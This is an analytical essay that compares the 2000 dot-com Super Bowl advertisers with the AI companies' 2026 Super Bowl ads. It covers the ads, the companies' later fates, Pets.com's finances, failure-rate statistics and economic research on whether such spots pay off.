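Pets.com ran the best-known dot-com ad. Its mascot, a dog made from a sock, sang Chicago's "If You Leave Me Now" on behalf of pets whose owners were going out. The idea was that owners could stay home and order pet food online. The ad was expensive to produce. The Hustle, citing USA Today, lists 150 people, a 20-piece orchestra and a school of fish among those involved.

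In one of E-Trade's three commercials, two men and a chimpanzee danced to "La Cucaracha" for most of the ad before a caption joked that the company had wasted $2 million. In another, doctors discovered that a patient had money "coming out the wazoo". E-Trade could joke about the waste partly because it was already well known, but the joke would have been too close to the truth for a company with $6 million in the bank.

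OnMoney.com, a site for managing personal finances, showed a man alone in a room full of paper. The papers formed a monster and attacked him, and he survived by opening his laptop, which sucked the monster in. The commercial presented a problem and a solution but did not explain how the site worked. AutoTrader.com's commercial was more direct, showing roughly what its site did. A man in an empty white room said he needed a car, and the cars rushing past him thinned out as he made his choices.

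Some of the smaller companies presented their lack of time or skill as a selling point. LifeMinders showed typed text on a yellow background while "Chopsticks" played on the piano, and called its ad the worst commercial of the game. A former executive told The Hustle that the company made the ad in six days and spent more at the bar than on production. Computer.com interviewed its founders' relatives, and OurBeginning.com showed brides fighting over invitations. A viewer could have enjoyed any of these ads without knowing what the company sold, though LifeMinders did explain its service in the text.

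### What the AI companies' spots said

The AI spots more often demonstrated the product. Google's followed a mother who used Gemini to help her young son prepare for a move to a new house. OpenAI's spot, "You Can Just Build Things", went from children making things to adults writing software, and ended with Codex. In Genspark's, the actor Matthew Broderick told office workers to take Monday off and let the product do their spreadsheets and slides. According to iSpot, Genspark's own system wrote the script.

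Amazon's commercial joked about the fear of AI. In it, the actor Chris Hemsworth was convinced that Alexa+ was plotting to kill him until it offered to book him a spa treatment. Microsoft's commercial showed people in the NFL using Copilot to chart players' statistics. These commercials advertised new features of familiar brands, which very few dot-coms could do.

AI.com's ad came closest to the dot-com style. Two glowing objects flew around each other in space and collided to form the company's logo. The ad then displayed "AGI is coming" and invited viewers to claim a username. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people at most mental work. *The Frontier Myth in Motion* (The California Tech, 2026) notes that the three sample usernames were @mark, @sam and @elon, after well-known technology executives. The ad didn't show the product. *AI.com launches with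 Super Bowl ad, signals push to mainstream AI agents* (afaqs!) describes it as a personal agent that connects to other software and carries out everyday tasks.

Marszalek reportedly paid $70 million for the company's domain, almost nine times the average price of a spot. Computer.com's founders had also counted on their web address to attract customers. One of them, Mike Zapolin, told The Hustle he had thought success was a sure bet because they owned the domain name and the phone number 1-800-Computers, which were "self-explanatory".

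### The dispute over Claude's spots

Anthropic's campaign was unusual because it attacked a competitor's business plan. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Anthropic released four short films on 4 February. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that each opened with a single word: "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" or "Treachery". In each film, someone asks a person playing a chatbot for personal advice, and the advice turns into a sales pitch.

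Two of the films aired on game day. In the 60-second spot before the game, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother. The answer begins sensibly, then recommends a dating site for meeting older women (Muse by Clios, *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad*). In the 30-second spot during the game, a man doing pull-ups asks how to get visible abdominal muscles quickly, and a trainer suggests insoles to make him look taller.

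The films Anthropic first released ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." AdExchanger reported that both television spots ended that way, but the one that aired during the game did not. The Verge Today's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) and the advertising site Creative Salon both give a milder ending, which says that there is a time and place for ads, and that it is not in conversations with AI. The new line no longer implied that a competitor was about to do something wrong. It appeared after OpenAI complained, but Marketing Brew reports that Anthropic had always planned the change so that the second spot would build on the first.

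OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied on the day of the release. In a post that afaqs! (2026) reproduces in part, he said the commercials were funny and had made him laugh, but called them "clearly dishonest" because, he said, OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly what they showed. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who can't pay for a subscription. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's head of marketing, told Marketing Brew that the spots were effective and funny but "untrue".

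The objection holds for the scenes but not for the closing line. Ads were coming to ChatGPT, and AdExchanger points out that Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. But the films showed a chatbot slipping a sponsor's product into its advice, which OpenAI had said it would not do. Anthropic could answer that this was satire and that the films named no company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, went further and said on television that the commercial was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us". That is hard to accept, since the original closing line set Claude apart from AI products that would carry ads, and ChatGPT was the obvious one.

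## What became of the 2000 advertisers

Most of the dot-coms that advertised in the 2000 Super Bowl had not failed by the end of that year. Of the 14 advertisers that had started on the web, two had closed and one had sold itself. By the end of 2002, seven of the 14 had closed or sold themselves cheaply.

The table sorts the advertisers by their outcome at the end of 2002: closed, sold cheaply, sold at a good price, or still operating. Much of the information for 2000 comes from E-Commerce Times' *The Super Bowl Shakeout Stakeout* (2001), which followed up on the advertisers a year after the game.

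| Company | What it sold | End of 2000 | End of 2002 | Fate since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrader.com | Car listings | Operating | Operating | Still operating |
| Computer.com | Help for new computer owners | Sold | Sold cheaply | Its web address now belongs to an AI computing service |
| e1040.com | Online tax returns | Unclear | Unclear | Defunct; its parent company merged with another in 2013 |
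| Epidemic.com | Advertising links in people's email | Closed in June | Closed | n/a |
| E-Stamp.com | Postage printed from a computer | Leaving the postage business | Sold cheaply | A competitor bought its name and patents |
| HotJobs.com | Job listings | Operating | Sold at a good price to Yahoo | Monster bought it in 2010 and closed it |
| LastMinuteTravel.com | Late travel deals | Operating | Operating | Merged with Tourico Holidays in 2004; still operating |
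| LifeMinders.com | Email reminders | Operating at a heavy loss | Sold cheaply | n/a |
| Monster.com | Job listings | Operating | Operating | Randstad bought it in 2016; bankrupt in 2025 |
| Netpliance | A simple device for going online | Operating | Operating in another business | Became TippingPoint; 3Com bought it in 2005 |
| OnMoney.com | Tools for managing personal finances | Apparently operating | Closed | n/a |
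| OurBeginning.com | Wedding stationery | Operating | Sold, probably cheaply | Neither the buyer nor the price is public |
| Pets.com | Pet supplies | Closed in November | Closed | n/a |
| WebMD | Health information | Operating, but cutting jobs | Operating | Internet Brands bought it in 2017; still operating |

The sale of Computer.com is the least certain entry. Schroeder (2008) reported in *The Dot-Com Super Bowl* that the founders sold the company to the office supplies chain Office Depot ten months after their commercial. Multichannel Merchant's *Office Depot Acquires Two Dot-Coms* describes Office Depot's purchase of Computers4Sure.com, a company with a very similar name but a different founder. Someone may have confused the two companies, although Schroeder had interviewed both Computer.com founders for public radio, and they would know who bought their company.

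The price was probably low. Mike Zapolin, one of the founders, told The Hustle that the commercial had given the company credibility and assets, and that he had used these to pay off some of its notes to investors. He considered this a decent result because "most people got zero" from their dot-coms.

### How the failure rate changes

The share of the 14 that failed depends heavily on the date and on whether a sale counts as a failure.

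| What counts as failure | End of 2000 | End of 2001 | End of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) | 3 (21%) |
| Closing or selling cheaply | 3 (21%) | 5 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Closing or selling at any price | 3 (21%) | 5 (36%) | 8 (57%) |

These figures exclude e1040.com, whose closing date is unclear. Counting it as an early failure would add seven percentage points to every cell. "Most" would then be true for the end of 2002 in the second row as well as the third, but still false for 2000 and 2001.

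The Hustle wrote that eight of the 11 start-ups it counted had gone bankrupt or sold themselves in fire sales by "the very next year", and the newsletter International Man changed this to "within a year". Only five of the known closures and sales had happened by the end of 2001. LifeMinders, one of The Hustle's examples, completed its sale almost 21 months after the game.

The Hustle also left out dot-coms that had a corporate parent, which raises the failure rate. Monster belonged to the recruitment advertising company TMP Worldwide and AutoTrader to the media company Cox Enterprises, and both websites outlasted most of the other advertisers.

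Including the five older companies that advertised a web address lowers the share of advertisers that closed or sold cheaply by the end of 2002 to seven of 19, or 37%. All five survived past 2002. Hewlett-Packard bought EDS in 2008, Morgan Stanley bought E-Trade in 2020, and Britannica, Kforce and MicroStrategy are still in business.

### The doubtful cases

Netpliance survived by dropping the internet device it had advertised, moving into network security and renaming itself TippingPoint. The network equipment maker 3Com later bought it for about $430 million. Counting Netpliance as a failure because it stopped selling the advertised product would raise the number of failures at the end of 2002 from seven to eight. Investors would care more about the value of its shares, and creditors about whether it paid its debts.

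HotJobs no longer exists either, but Yahoo paid about $436 million for it. Venture investors back companies partly in the hope of such a sale, so it makes little sense to group HotJobs with Pets.com. Yahoo later sold the site to HotJobs' old competitor Monster, which closed it.

WebMD was in trouble in 2000. In September it announced plans to cut 1,100 jobs by the end of 2001, E-Commerce Times reported. It recovered, and its website is still one of the best-known sources of health information in the United States. AutoTrader more clearly survived, but it is weaker evidence about start-ups because it had Cox's backing when new investors became hard to find.

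Monster listed 470,630 jobs in January 2001, up from 260,000 a year earlier. It later merged with another job site, CareerBuilder, and the combined company filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, more than 25 years after the game. That is too late to count as "soon", so the bankruptcy doesn't support premise 2.

### How Pets.com ran out of money

Pets.com sold goods for less than it paid for them. In Pets.com's *Form 10-Q* (2000), a quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company gave its results for the nine months around the game:

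| Quarter | Sales | Cost of the goods sold | Marketing and sales | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1999 | $5.2 million | $11.6 million | $30.7 million | $42.4 million |
| January to March 2000 | $7.7 million | $12.5 million | $28.9 million | $39.1 million |
| April to June 2000 | $8.8 million | $10.5 million | $17.1 million | $24.1 million |

In late 1999, Pets.com spent $2.24 on goods for every dollar customers paid, before marketing and staff costs. By the spring of 2000 this had fallen to $1.20. The business was improving quickly, with more customers and smaller losses, but it still lost money on the average order.

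Pets.com needed new money to survive. It began 2000 with $30.2 million in cash and used $68.1 million on operations and investments in the first half of the year. It could do so only because it raised $75.3 million by going public on 11 February, 12 days after the game. In January, an affiliate of Disney, whose ABC network broadcast the game, had also taken shares in exchange for about $11 million of advertising rights on ABC. Pets.com may therefore have paid for its Super Bowl spot partly in shares, though the filing doesn't specify which airtime the deal covered.

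At the end of June, Pets.com had $37.2 million left. It was losing $24.1 million a quarter, so at that rate the money would last until about the middle of November. The company announced its closure on 7 November.

Pets.com first tried to raise more money, then looked for a buyer. Pinsent Masons' *Pets.com to be put to sleep* reported that the company needed another $20 million to $30 million and did not expect a profit before 2002. Richtmyer's *Pets.com at its tail end* (2000) reported that it approached about 50 prospective buyers and that fewer than eight were willing even to visit. Amazon, which owned about 30% of the company, did not rescue it. Pets.com laid off 255 of its 320 employees.

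Pets.com shut itself down in what the company called an "orderly wind down", according to Richtmyer. The Hustle wrote incorrectly that it "declared bankruptcy". InternetNews' *Pets.com Slinks Off* reported that stockholders approved the liquidation at a special meeting the following January.

People disagreed about whether the idea behind Pets.com was at fault. Julie Wainwright, its chief executive, blamed a "very, very difficult environment" for internet companies that sold to consumers. The venture capitalist George Zachary blamed the product, arguing in the Los Angeles Times article *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down* that the owner of a hungry dog would find it easier to drive to a store than to order food online. The accounts give both explanations some support. Investors had become much more cautious, but Pets.com needed their money because what its customers paid didn't cover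 its costs.

### Epidemic.com, LifeMinders and E-Stamp

Epidemic.com failed faster and for simpler reasons. It paid people to put links to internet businesses in their outgoing email, and hoped to charge those businesses more than it paid the senders. The company had started only in September 1999. According to E-Commerce Times, its chief executive, Kelly Wanser, told the news service Newsbytes after the game that the spot was "definitely worth the money", and cited strong traffic and more than 100 inquiries from advertisers.

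Epidemic.com closed in June 2000, less than five months after the Super Bowl. Mental Floss' *8 Super Bowl Commercials From Defunct Companies* reports that it spent the $7.6 million from its first round of investment in less than a year. It had tried to merge with a California company, but the deal fell through. The Nasdaq was still well above its later lows when Epidemic.com closed, so the company failed without a long crash. A company with so little money could fail after a single deal or funding round fell through.

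LifeMinders had plenty of money but could not stay independent. It sent free email reminders on subjects such as birthdays, car maintenance and pets, and charged companies to advertise in them. ClickZ's *LifeMinders Drops CEO, Wireless Unit* put its 2000 revenue at $53.9 million, up 285%, and its net loss at $109.5 million. Nearly half of that loss came from writing off smartRay, a wireless business that LifeMinders had bought that year and then abandoned.

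LifeMinders' customers then stopped buying advertising. By May 2001, its revenue had dropped by more than half, and the company announced that it had little prospect of ever making a profit. In July, Cross Media Marketing agreed to buy it for $68.1 million in cash and shares. According to ClickZ's *LifeMinders Finds Buyer*, LifeMinders still had just over $50 million in cash, so the buyer was paying only about $18 million for everything else, including a list of 20 million email subscribers.

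Cross Media's offer for LifeMinders was 72% above the previous market price, which implies that investors had valued the whole company at about $40 million, less than its cash. At its peak, LifeMinders had been worth $2.3 billion. InternetNews' *Cross Media Marketing Closes on LifeMinders* (2001) reported that stockholders approved the sale in October.

E-Stamp's case differs because another company made its idea work. E-Stamp was the first company to sell postage that customers could print from a computer, and the first to win US Postal Service approval for the technology. *E-Stamp To Abandon Online Postage* (2000), an Associated Press story published by News On 6, reported that the company gave up the postage business that November and laid off about 30% of its staff, after a 25% cut in July. E-Stamp lost $112.8 million in 2000.

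The next April, E-Stamp agreed to merge with Learn2.com, an online training company. E-Stamp then sold its name and patents to its competitor Stamps.com for $7.5 million, according to E-Commerce Times' *Stamps.com Buys E-Stamp Name and Patents*. Stamps.com was losing money too, but it had cut its staff from more than 500 to fewer than 200, and its sales were rising. It continued to sell postage for many years.

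### What happened to the shares

The advertisers' shareholders did worse than the companies. Kathleen Pender reported in the San Francisco Chronicle on 13 September 2000 that the shares of every listed dot-com that had advertised in the game had fallen since. The Nasdaq Composite, by contrast, stood at about 3,900 that week, almost exactly its level on the eve of the game.

E-Trade, the strongest of the companies with an online business, closed at $21.06 the day after the game. E-Commerce Times reported that the stock fell as low as $6.66 on 21 December, then recovered to between $11 and $12 by January 2001. That was still almost half below its close after the game, compared with the Nasdaq's 36% fall by the end of 2000.

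Shares in younger companies lost nearly all their value. LifeMinders traded at $64 in the spring of 2000, according to InternetNews' *Net Stocks Tack on Another Loss*, and Cross Media's offer the next year was worth about $2.43 a share, 96% less. Pets.com went public at $11 a share. Nine months later, on the day it announced that it was shutting down, its shares closed at 22 cents, down 98%.

Premise 2 looks much stronger if "failed" means that shareholders lost most of their money than if it means that the company closed. But the shareholder definition covers only the listed companies. It also makes the premise less informative, because shares in most internet companies fell steeply after March 2000, whether or not the company had advertised on television.

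### Whether the advertisers did worse than other dot-coms

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* that about half of dot-coms failed. People typically guess 90%, according to VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business*.

Goldfarb and colleagues started with 1,142 business proposals that a single venture capital fund had received. They kept 788 internet companies that had built a website and put something on sale. They found that 48% of the services were still on offer in 2004, either from the original company or from one that had bought it.

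The dot-coms' failure rate was fairly typical of a young industry. On average, about 14% of the companies in the sample closed each year. Among early American carmakers, the rate was 15% a year from 1900 to 1909 and 21% in the shakeout of 1910 and 1911. Among tire makers, it was 30% in 1921. Established manufacturing is safer, and about two thirds of new entrants survive for five years.

The same test is hard to apply to the Super Bowl advertisers because a sale can count as survival. Five of the 14 (36%) clearly pass: AutoTrader, HotJobs, LastMinuteTravel, Monster and WebMD. A looser reading that includes companies that sold themselves, merged or changed their business instead of closing would add Computer.com, E-Stamp, LifeMinders, Netpliance and OurBeginning, for a total of ten (71%). The 48% that Goldfarb and colleagues found falls between these two results and would be about seven companies.

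Fourteen companies are too few to show a modest difference in survival between advertisers and other dot-coms. If each advertiser had the same 48% chance of surviving as any other dot-com, five or fewer would survive about 26% of the time, so even the stricter count is unremarkable. Only three or fewer survivors, with a probability of about 4%, would have been surprising. The evidence is even weaker than these probabilities imply, because they assume the companies' fates were independent and the same crash hit them all.

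However, even a group this small is enough to rule out extreme claims. If only 10% of dot-coms survived, as is popularly guessed, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or more of the 14 would survive.

The 48% figure may not apply to Super Bowl advertisers, because many companies in the sample were small and only 41% had received any private investment. An advertiser that could spend $2 million on 30 seconds of television had far more money than most of them. But Goldfarb and colleagues also looked separately at the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million. Half of those had closed, 17 had paid their investors out through a sale or a share offering, and 52 were still running as private companies. In the full sample, the researchers found no measurable relationship between how much a company had raised and how likely it was to survive.

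The other objection is that survival is a weak measure of success, because a company may keep a website running for years without repaying its investors. Goldfarb and colleagues estimated that, among the well-funded companies, the 86 that had closed or paid out returned -44.5% a year to investors. They attribute this to the dot-coms' strategy of growing first and profiting later, known as "Get Big Fast". They argue that it was wrong for most internet businesses and that many of the ideas could have worked on a smaller scale. David Kirsch, one of the three researchers, suggested in a 2006 release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business that there may even have been too few dot-coms.

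A Super Bowl ad was an especially visible way to pursue a strategy of getting big fast. If that strategy was harmful, the advertisers should have done worse than average. By the stricter count they may have, but the evidence is too thin to support a firmer conclusion.

Dot-coms look worse than earlier start-ups in research reported by Datamation. Of 1,842 companies that received their first funding in 1999, 22% had already closed, compared with an average of 15% for companies that started in the previous seven years. This is compatible with Goldfarb and colleagues' result, because the research covers a shorter period and compares dot-com era companies with start-ups in a calmer market. The advertisers closed at a similar rate, with three of the 14, or 21%, closed by the end of 2002.

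### The 2001 game

By October 2000, four of the 2000 game's internet advertisers had signed up for the next game, on 28 January 2001: E-Trade, HotJobs, Monster and EDS. Tony Taranto, who negotiated the advertising for CBS, told Naraine that the network expected a few more. "If their business model works, they'll be in the game", Taranto said. No others advertised. News reports usually give the total as three because they leave out EDS.

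CBS News' *More Ad Bucks, Less Dot.Com Ads* reported that 14 of the 17 dot-coms that advertised in 2000 were missing in 2001, and blamed business failures, the stock market and new objectives "such as making a profit". Most of the missing companies had not failed. If the 17 were the same ones that Salon had named, only Pets.com, Epidemic.com and Computer.com had closed or sold themselves by then. The others, including WebMD and AutoTrader, were still in business but had stopped buying Super Bowl spots. Their sudden absence probably helps explain why people remember the whole group as collapsing within a year.

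Super Bowl spots did not become cheaper without the dot-com advertisers. MediaPost's *Super Bowl Ads From Dot-Coms Disappear* (2001) put the average price at $2.3 million, and E-Commerce Times put it at $2.5 million. Volkswagen and Levi Strauss bought Super Bowl time for the first time, and Anheuser-Busch ran seven beer commercials.

Two of the three remaining dot-coms, Monster and HotJobs, were job sites, which suited a year of layoffs. Monster's earlier commercials had encouraged viewers to leave dull jobs for better ones. Its 2001 commercial showed a software engineer lovingly smelling new business cards, which Time interpreted to mean that viewers were terrified of unemployment. HotJobs replaced its usual brash humor with a quiet commercial about a steel marble rolling through a city to join a children's game.

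E-Trade, which also sponsored the halftime show, brought back the chimpanzee from its earlier ad joking about wasting $2 million. In the new ad, the chimpanzee passed through a ghost town of failed dot-coms with names such as PimentoLoaf.com and teared up when it found what looked like the body of the Pets.com sock puppet. Pets.com later sold the rights to the puppet for $125,000, and it became the mascot of a car loan company.

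## Why unprofitable companies buy Super Bowl spots, and what they get

Premise 3 is that a crowd of commercials from one new industry marks the peak of a bubble. Unless that is a coincidence, something about a peak must push young companies to buy Super Bowl time. There are four usual explanations for why an unprofitable company would do this: it is racing rivals to become known, it is proving its strength, it wants to impress investors and others besides ordinary customers, or money is easy to get and everyone else is doing it. The first two would make sense in a healthy industry.

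### A race to become known

In some markets the largest company takes most of the business. Employers post jobs where the job seekers are, and job seekers look where the jobs are, so a job site that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Suppose such a market will eventually be worth $1 billion to the winner. Raising a company's chance of winning by one percentage point is then worth $10 million, so an $8 million spot that does this pays for itself, even if the company isn't profitable yet.

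Every rival can do the same calculation. If ten companies each buy a spot and the ads cancel each other out, together they have spent $80 million without changing anyone's chances. But a company that drops out alone falls behind. Companies should therefore buy more spots while their industry is young and has no clear leader, and fewer once it has one, whatever share prices are doing. A bubble could still increase the number of advertisers, since companies that overestimate the value of becoming the leader will pay more to compete.

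Monster's 1999 commercial persuaded many dot-coms that a Super Bowl spot was worth buying. In it, children said with straight faces that they hoped for dull, thankless careers. According to The Drum's *World’s best ads ever #33* (2022), Monster spent $4 million on the commercial, around 17% of its marketing budget for the year, and searches on the site more than doubled. Jeff Taylor, who ran the company, told The Christian Science Monitor that traffic rose sixfold within two minutes.

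The longer-term gain is harder to measure. InternetNews' *Monster.com Unveils New Campaign* reports that Monster credited the commercial with raising its monthly visits from 4.7 million to more than 9 million. Boston University's *What Makes a Memorable Super Bowl Ad* quotes Ad Age, which gave a much lower starting point of 1.5 million visitors a month. Monster also kept running the commercial for the rest of the year, and Taylor attributed the success to sustained advertising.

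HotJobs took a bigger risk in 1999. It spent over $2 million, about half its annual revenue, on one spot, and ten minutes later its site locked people out because it couldn't handle the traffic. InternetNews later quoted HotJobs' chief executive, Richard Johnson, as saying that the numbers of employers and job seekers on the site had since doubled. A company deciding in late 1999 whether to advertise therefore had two encouraging examples. Both were job sites, and both had advertised in a year when only three dot-coms competed for viewers' attention.

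### Spending as proof of strength

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* (1974) that when people can judge a product's quality only by using it, an advertisement can inform them even if it says nothing useful about the product. Customers are more likely to buy a good product again, so its maker gains more from each person who tries it and can afford to spend more on attracting them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned this into a formal model in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), where a company chooses both its price and its advertising. Economists call such spending a costly signal, because it persuades buyers only if a weak company could not afford it or would not earn the money back.

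Suppose a spot costs $8 million and viewers believe that only the maker of a good product would pay for one. A million of them try the product, at no profit to the seller. If it is good, 400,000 stay and bring in $30 of profit each, or $12 million, so the company makes $4 million after paying for the spot. If it is bad, only 100,000 stay and bring in $3 million, so the company loses $5 million. A company that knows its product is bad therefore won't buy a spot, and the viewers' belief is correct. The same reasoning holds at any price between $3 million and $12 million. If spots cost $2 million, makers of bad products would buy them too, and viewers would learn nothing from seeing one.

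If this theory is right, many spots from one industry are a good sign for that industry, and the companies that advertise should outlast those that don't. The theory also explains why a commercial doesn't need to describe anything. E-Trade's did little more than joke about having wasted $2 million. But the advertisers of 2000 did not clearly outlast other dot-coms, and the signal may have failed for two reasons.

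A Super Bowl spot that would signal a good product in calmer times can fail to do so when investors are overexcited, because a weak company may then have another way to get its money back. Suppose an $8 million spot brings in only $3 million from customers because the product is bad. If the publicity also lets the company's owners sell shares for $6 million more than the shares are worth, the total is $9 million and the spot is still worth buying.

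The theory also works only if loyal customers are profitable. Pets.com lost money on the average order, so returning customers didn't help it recover the cost of the commercial. If Funk and Smith are right that each new user adds to AI companies' losses, those companies' commercials would fail as signals for the same reason.

Some dot-coms hoped the expense would impress people. Angeltips.com, which matched entrepreneurs with investors, booked a $2 million spot with its start-up money. In ClickZ's *Super Bowl Ads Climb to $2M Apiece*, its marketing director said that the company had "not generated a dime yet", but that the exposure should build credibility and trust. An ad from a company with no revenue can show that it has persuaded someone to provide the money, but not that it expects to earn the money back.

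### Investors, staff and business customers

OurBeginning.com wanted its wedding stationery commercial to reach Wall Street as well as brides. According to an account in the Holmes Report by its public relations firm, Bennett & Company, OurBeginning.com asked in October 1999 for something big enough to get both consumers and the financial community to notice it, so that it could go public in early 2000. The firm's plan was to buy Super Bowl time and get as much press coverage from it as possible. The firm invited potential investors to a reception and sent tapes of the commercial to reporters.

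Johnson said his company, HotJobs, had raised money easily in 1999 as a direct result of its commercial. Joe Mandese, who edited a media industry newsletter, told The Christian Science Monitor that dot-coms had to convince investors they could reach their goals quickly, and that nothing did this better than becoming famous overnight.

Business customers were another audience. Michael Budowski, the head of OurBeginning.com, told Salon that the Super Bowl had "bought our company credibility" with large corporations and helped it win at least one $3 million customer. This claim is surprising because the company expected less than $1 million in revenue in its first year. David Stewart, a marketing professor, doubted that managers watch football to find suppliers. *The AI Super Brawl, NVIDIA’s OpenAI Gut Check, The World Eats Software* (Kantrowitz and Swant, 2026) says Anthropic probably aimed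 its 2026 commercials at businesses that buy AI. A well-known name may also help with hiring, though there is less evidence for that.

If companies advertise to impress investors, they should buy more Super Bowl spots in years when many of them are about to raise money. Such clusters also occur in healthy industries, but the tactic works best when investors buy shares because they have heard of a company rather than because they have studied it.

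*Can Companies Influence Investor Behaviour through Advertising* (Fehle, Tsyplakov and Zdorovtsov, 2005) examines advertisers' share prices after 19 Super Bowls between 1969 and 2001. Shares in companies that viewers could easily recognize from their commercials did better than movements in the wider market would predict. For those companies that also ran more commercials than average, this difference, called the abnormal return, was 0.45% in one day and 2% over 20 trading days. Buying through small trades was also unusually heavy, which suggests that ordinary investors were reacting to the publicity.

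The effect was small and did not extend to every advertiser. In an earlier draft, which a finance professor discussed in the blog post *Are you ready for some football* (2004), the researchers found no significant abnormal return for advertisers as a whole. They put the average at two commercials per advertiser. Most dot-coms in the 2000 game ran only one. The researchers also raised the possibility that companies advertise partly "to exploit investors’ misreaction". The professor found the evidence almost convincing but thought that getting noticed had only a minor influence on share prices.

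A higher share price brings a company money only when it sells shares. Pets.com raised its $75.3 million by selling shares soon after the 2000 game. If the commercial had raised the proceeds by 2%, the company would have gained about $1.5 million, less than the $2.2 million price of an average spot. By early May, according to Salon, HotJobs shares had dropped 60% and WebMD shares 69% since the day after the game, so the general fall in share prices had wiped out any lift of this size.

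Later research found that the public's interest in advertisers' shares was very brief. Chicago Booth's *A Blueprint for a Better Stock Exchange* describes how Branikas and Buchbinder used Google data from 2011 to 2018 to count searches that combined an advertiser's name with the word "stock". Across the 56 largest television markets, searches rose with the share of the population that had watched the game, but as Branikas said in *Research shows investors take stock of Super Bowl advertisers* (2021), "This spike only happens on Monday, and then it dies." He thought people would probably need to see a company's advertising more regularly before they bought its shares.

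These studies apply poorly to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were still private in February 2026, so viewers could not buy their shares on the stock market the next morning. Their investors were mostly large funds and companies that already knew them well. Anthropic was raising money at the time, at a valuation that Fortune (2026) reported as $350 billion, but a 30-second ad probably mattered little to investors on that scale.

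### Cheap money and imitation

Companies spend more freely when investors supply money on easy terms. Internet companies spent $3.1 billion on offline advertising in 1999, according to figures Salon cites. Stewart, the marketing professor, saw the same pattern in the early years of railroads, the telegraph, radio and television, when a surge of investment led to a surge of promotion.

Companies then choose where to spend the money by copying each other. Nigel Carr, who ran an advertising agency, told Salon that an unusual tactic works very well for the first company to try it, and then everyone copies it until it stops working. Dot-coms rushed to buy spots the year after Monster's success. The venture capitalist Neil Weintraut called the rush keeping up with the Joneses, and another investor, Donna Novitsky, blamed ego and excess.

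Edward Boches, creative director of Monster's advertising agency, asked before the game how a company could stand out when viewers had to remember ten names they had never heard. In Parker's *Ad Industry Vets Question Effectiveness of Dot-Com Super Bowl Spots* (2000), he said that an advertiser should already be somewhat known and have a unique offer. Few of the newcomers met both conditions.

Angeltips gave up its spot partly because so many others had bought one, and Screaming Media reportedly did the same when it learned that about a dozen dot-coms would be on the air. These decisions suggest that the two companies were weighing the value of a spot, which is some evidence against the view that dot-coms simply copied one another.

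This explanation is the most closely connected to a bubble, because money is especially easy to raise in one. But investors may also supply plenty of money to an industry that deserves it. Companies also book Super Bowl time well in advance, and OurBeginning.com settled on its plan in October 1999. A large number of advertisers is therefore better evidence of how easy it was to raise money the previous autumn than of what share prices will do in the next few weeks.

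Readily available investor money also affected the two groups differently. Computer.com spent $3.5 million of its $5.8 million on its commercials, so it needed new investors almost at once. Anthropic and OpenAI were each losing billions of dollars a year, so spending $8 million made little difference to how long their money would last. Spending so little relative to their budgets also couldn't prove much about either company.

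### Whether the spots raise sales

Most large brands that advertise in the Super Bowl do so every year, so researchers can't compare their sales in years with and without an ad. They compare cities instead. Companies buy their spots before anyone knows which teams will play, and more people watch in the cities whose teams reach the game. If sales of an advertised product then rise more in those cities than elsewhere, the commercial is the likely cause.

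Hartmann and Klapper (2018) used this method in *Super Bowl Ads*, comparing weekly sales of beer and soda across local television markets. They found that the gains after the game came mainly in weeks with other sporting events, so the commercials seem to have taught people to associate a brand with watching sport. Where an additional 10% of homes had watched the game, Budweiser's revenue was up to 4.7% higher in certain later weeks, according to INFORMS's *Are Super Bowl ads worth it* (2018).

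Super Bowl ads were much less profitable when a rival also advertised. According to Stanford University's *Super Bowl ads not profitable for competing brands, Stanford scholar says* (2015), which describes an earlier version of the research, Budweiser, the only beer with the right to advertise nationally during the game, earned an extra $96 million from its commercials, a return of 172%. Coca-Cola and Pepsi both advertised, and neither gained any profit to offset what it spent. Evenly matched rivals would be expected to cancel out each other's gains, which was a bad sign for a broadcast with three job sites advertising.

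The results changed considerably over time. Hot Air (2014) quotes a still earlier draft in which Hartmann and Klapper found no economically significant relationship between the advertising and sales. One reason may be that a soda company sells so much that an increase too small for researchers to detect would pay for a commercial.

Films make a better test because one commercial can cost a noticeable share of what a film earns. In *Super returns to Super Bowl ads*, Stephens-Davidowitz, Varian and Smith (2017) looked at 70 films that studios advertised in the Super Bowls of 2004 to 2014. The share of homes watching was about eight percentage points, or roughly 20%, higher in the two teams' home cities. From the difference in ticket sales between those cities and others, they estimated that a $3 million spot added about $8.4 million to the average film's opening weekend.

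The standard error is nearly half the size of the effect, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to nothing to about twice the estimate. The $8.4 million is also box office revenue, which studios share with theaters. But like a start-up, a film is new to most viewers, so the result suggests that Super Bowl advertising for unfamiliar products isn't necessarily a waste. A start-up still has the harder task, since a film needs each viewer to buy only once. Hartmann said that his research covered only established brands and that someone still needed to study companies trying to become known.

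### The response in 2000

Traffic to the dot-coms' websites rose immediately. The table shows the change in visitors around the game, using figures from Parker's *Super Bowl Ads Spur Traffic Gains* (2000) and *Jobs Site Reports Super Bowl Boost, and It Wasn’t an Advertiser* (2000).

| Website | Change in visitors | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| kforce.com | +2,600% | Media Metrix |
| Computer.com | +2,502% | PC Data Online |
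| Netpliance | +967% | PC Data Online |
| HotJobs.com | +240% | Media Metrix |
| Jobs.com, which did not advertise | +38% | Jobs.com |
| Monster.com | +4.5% | Media Metrix |

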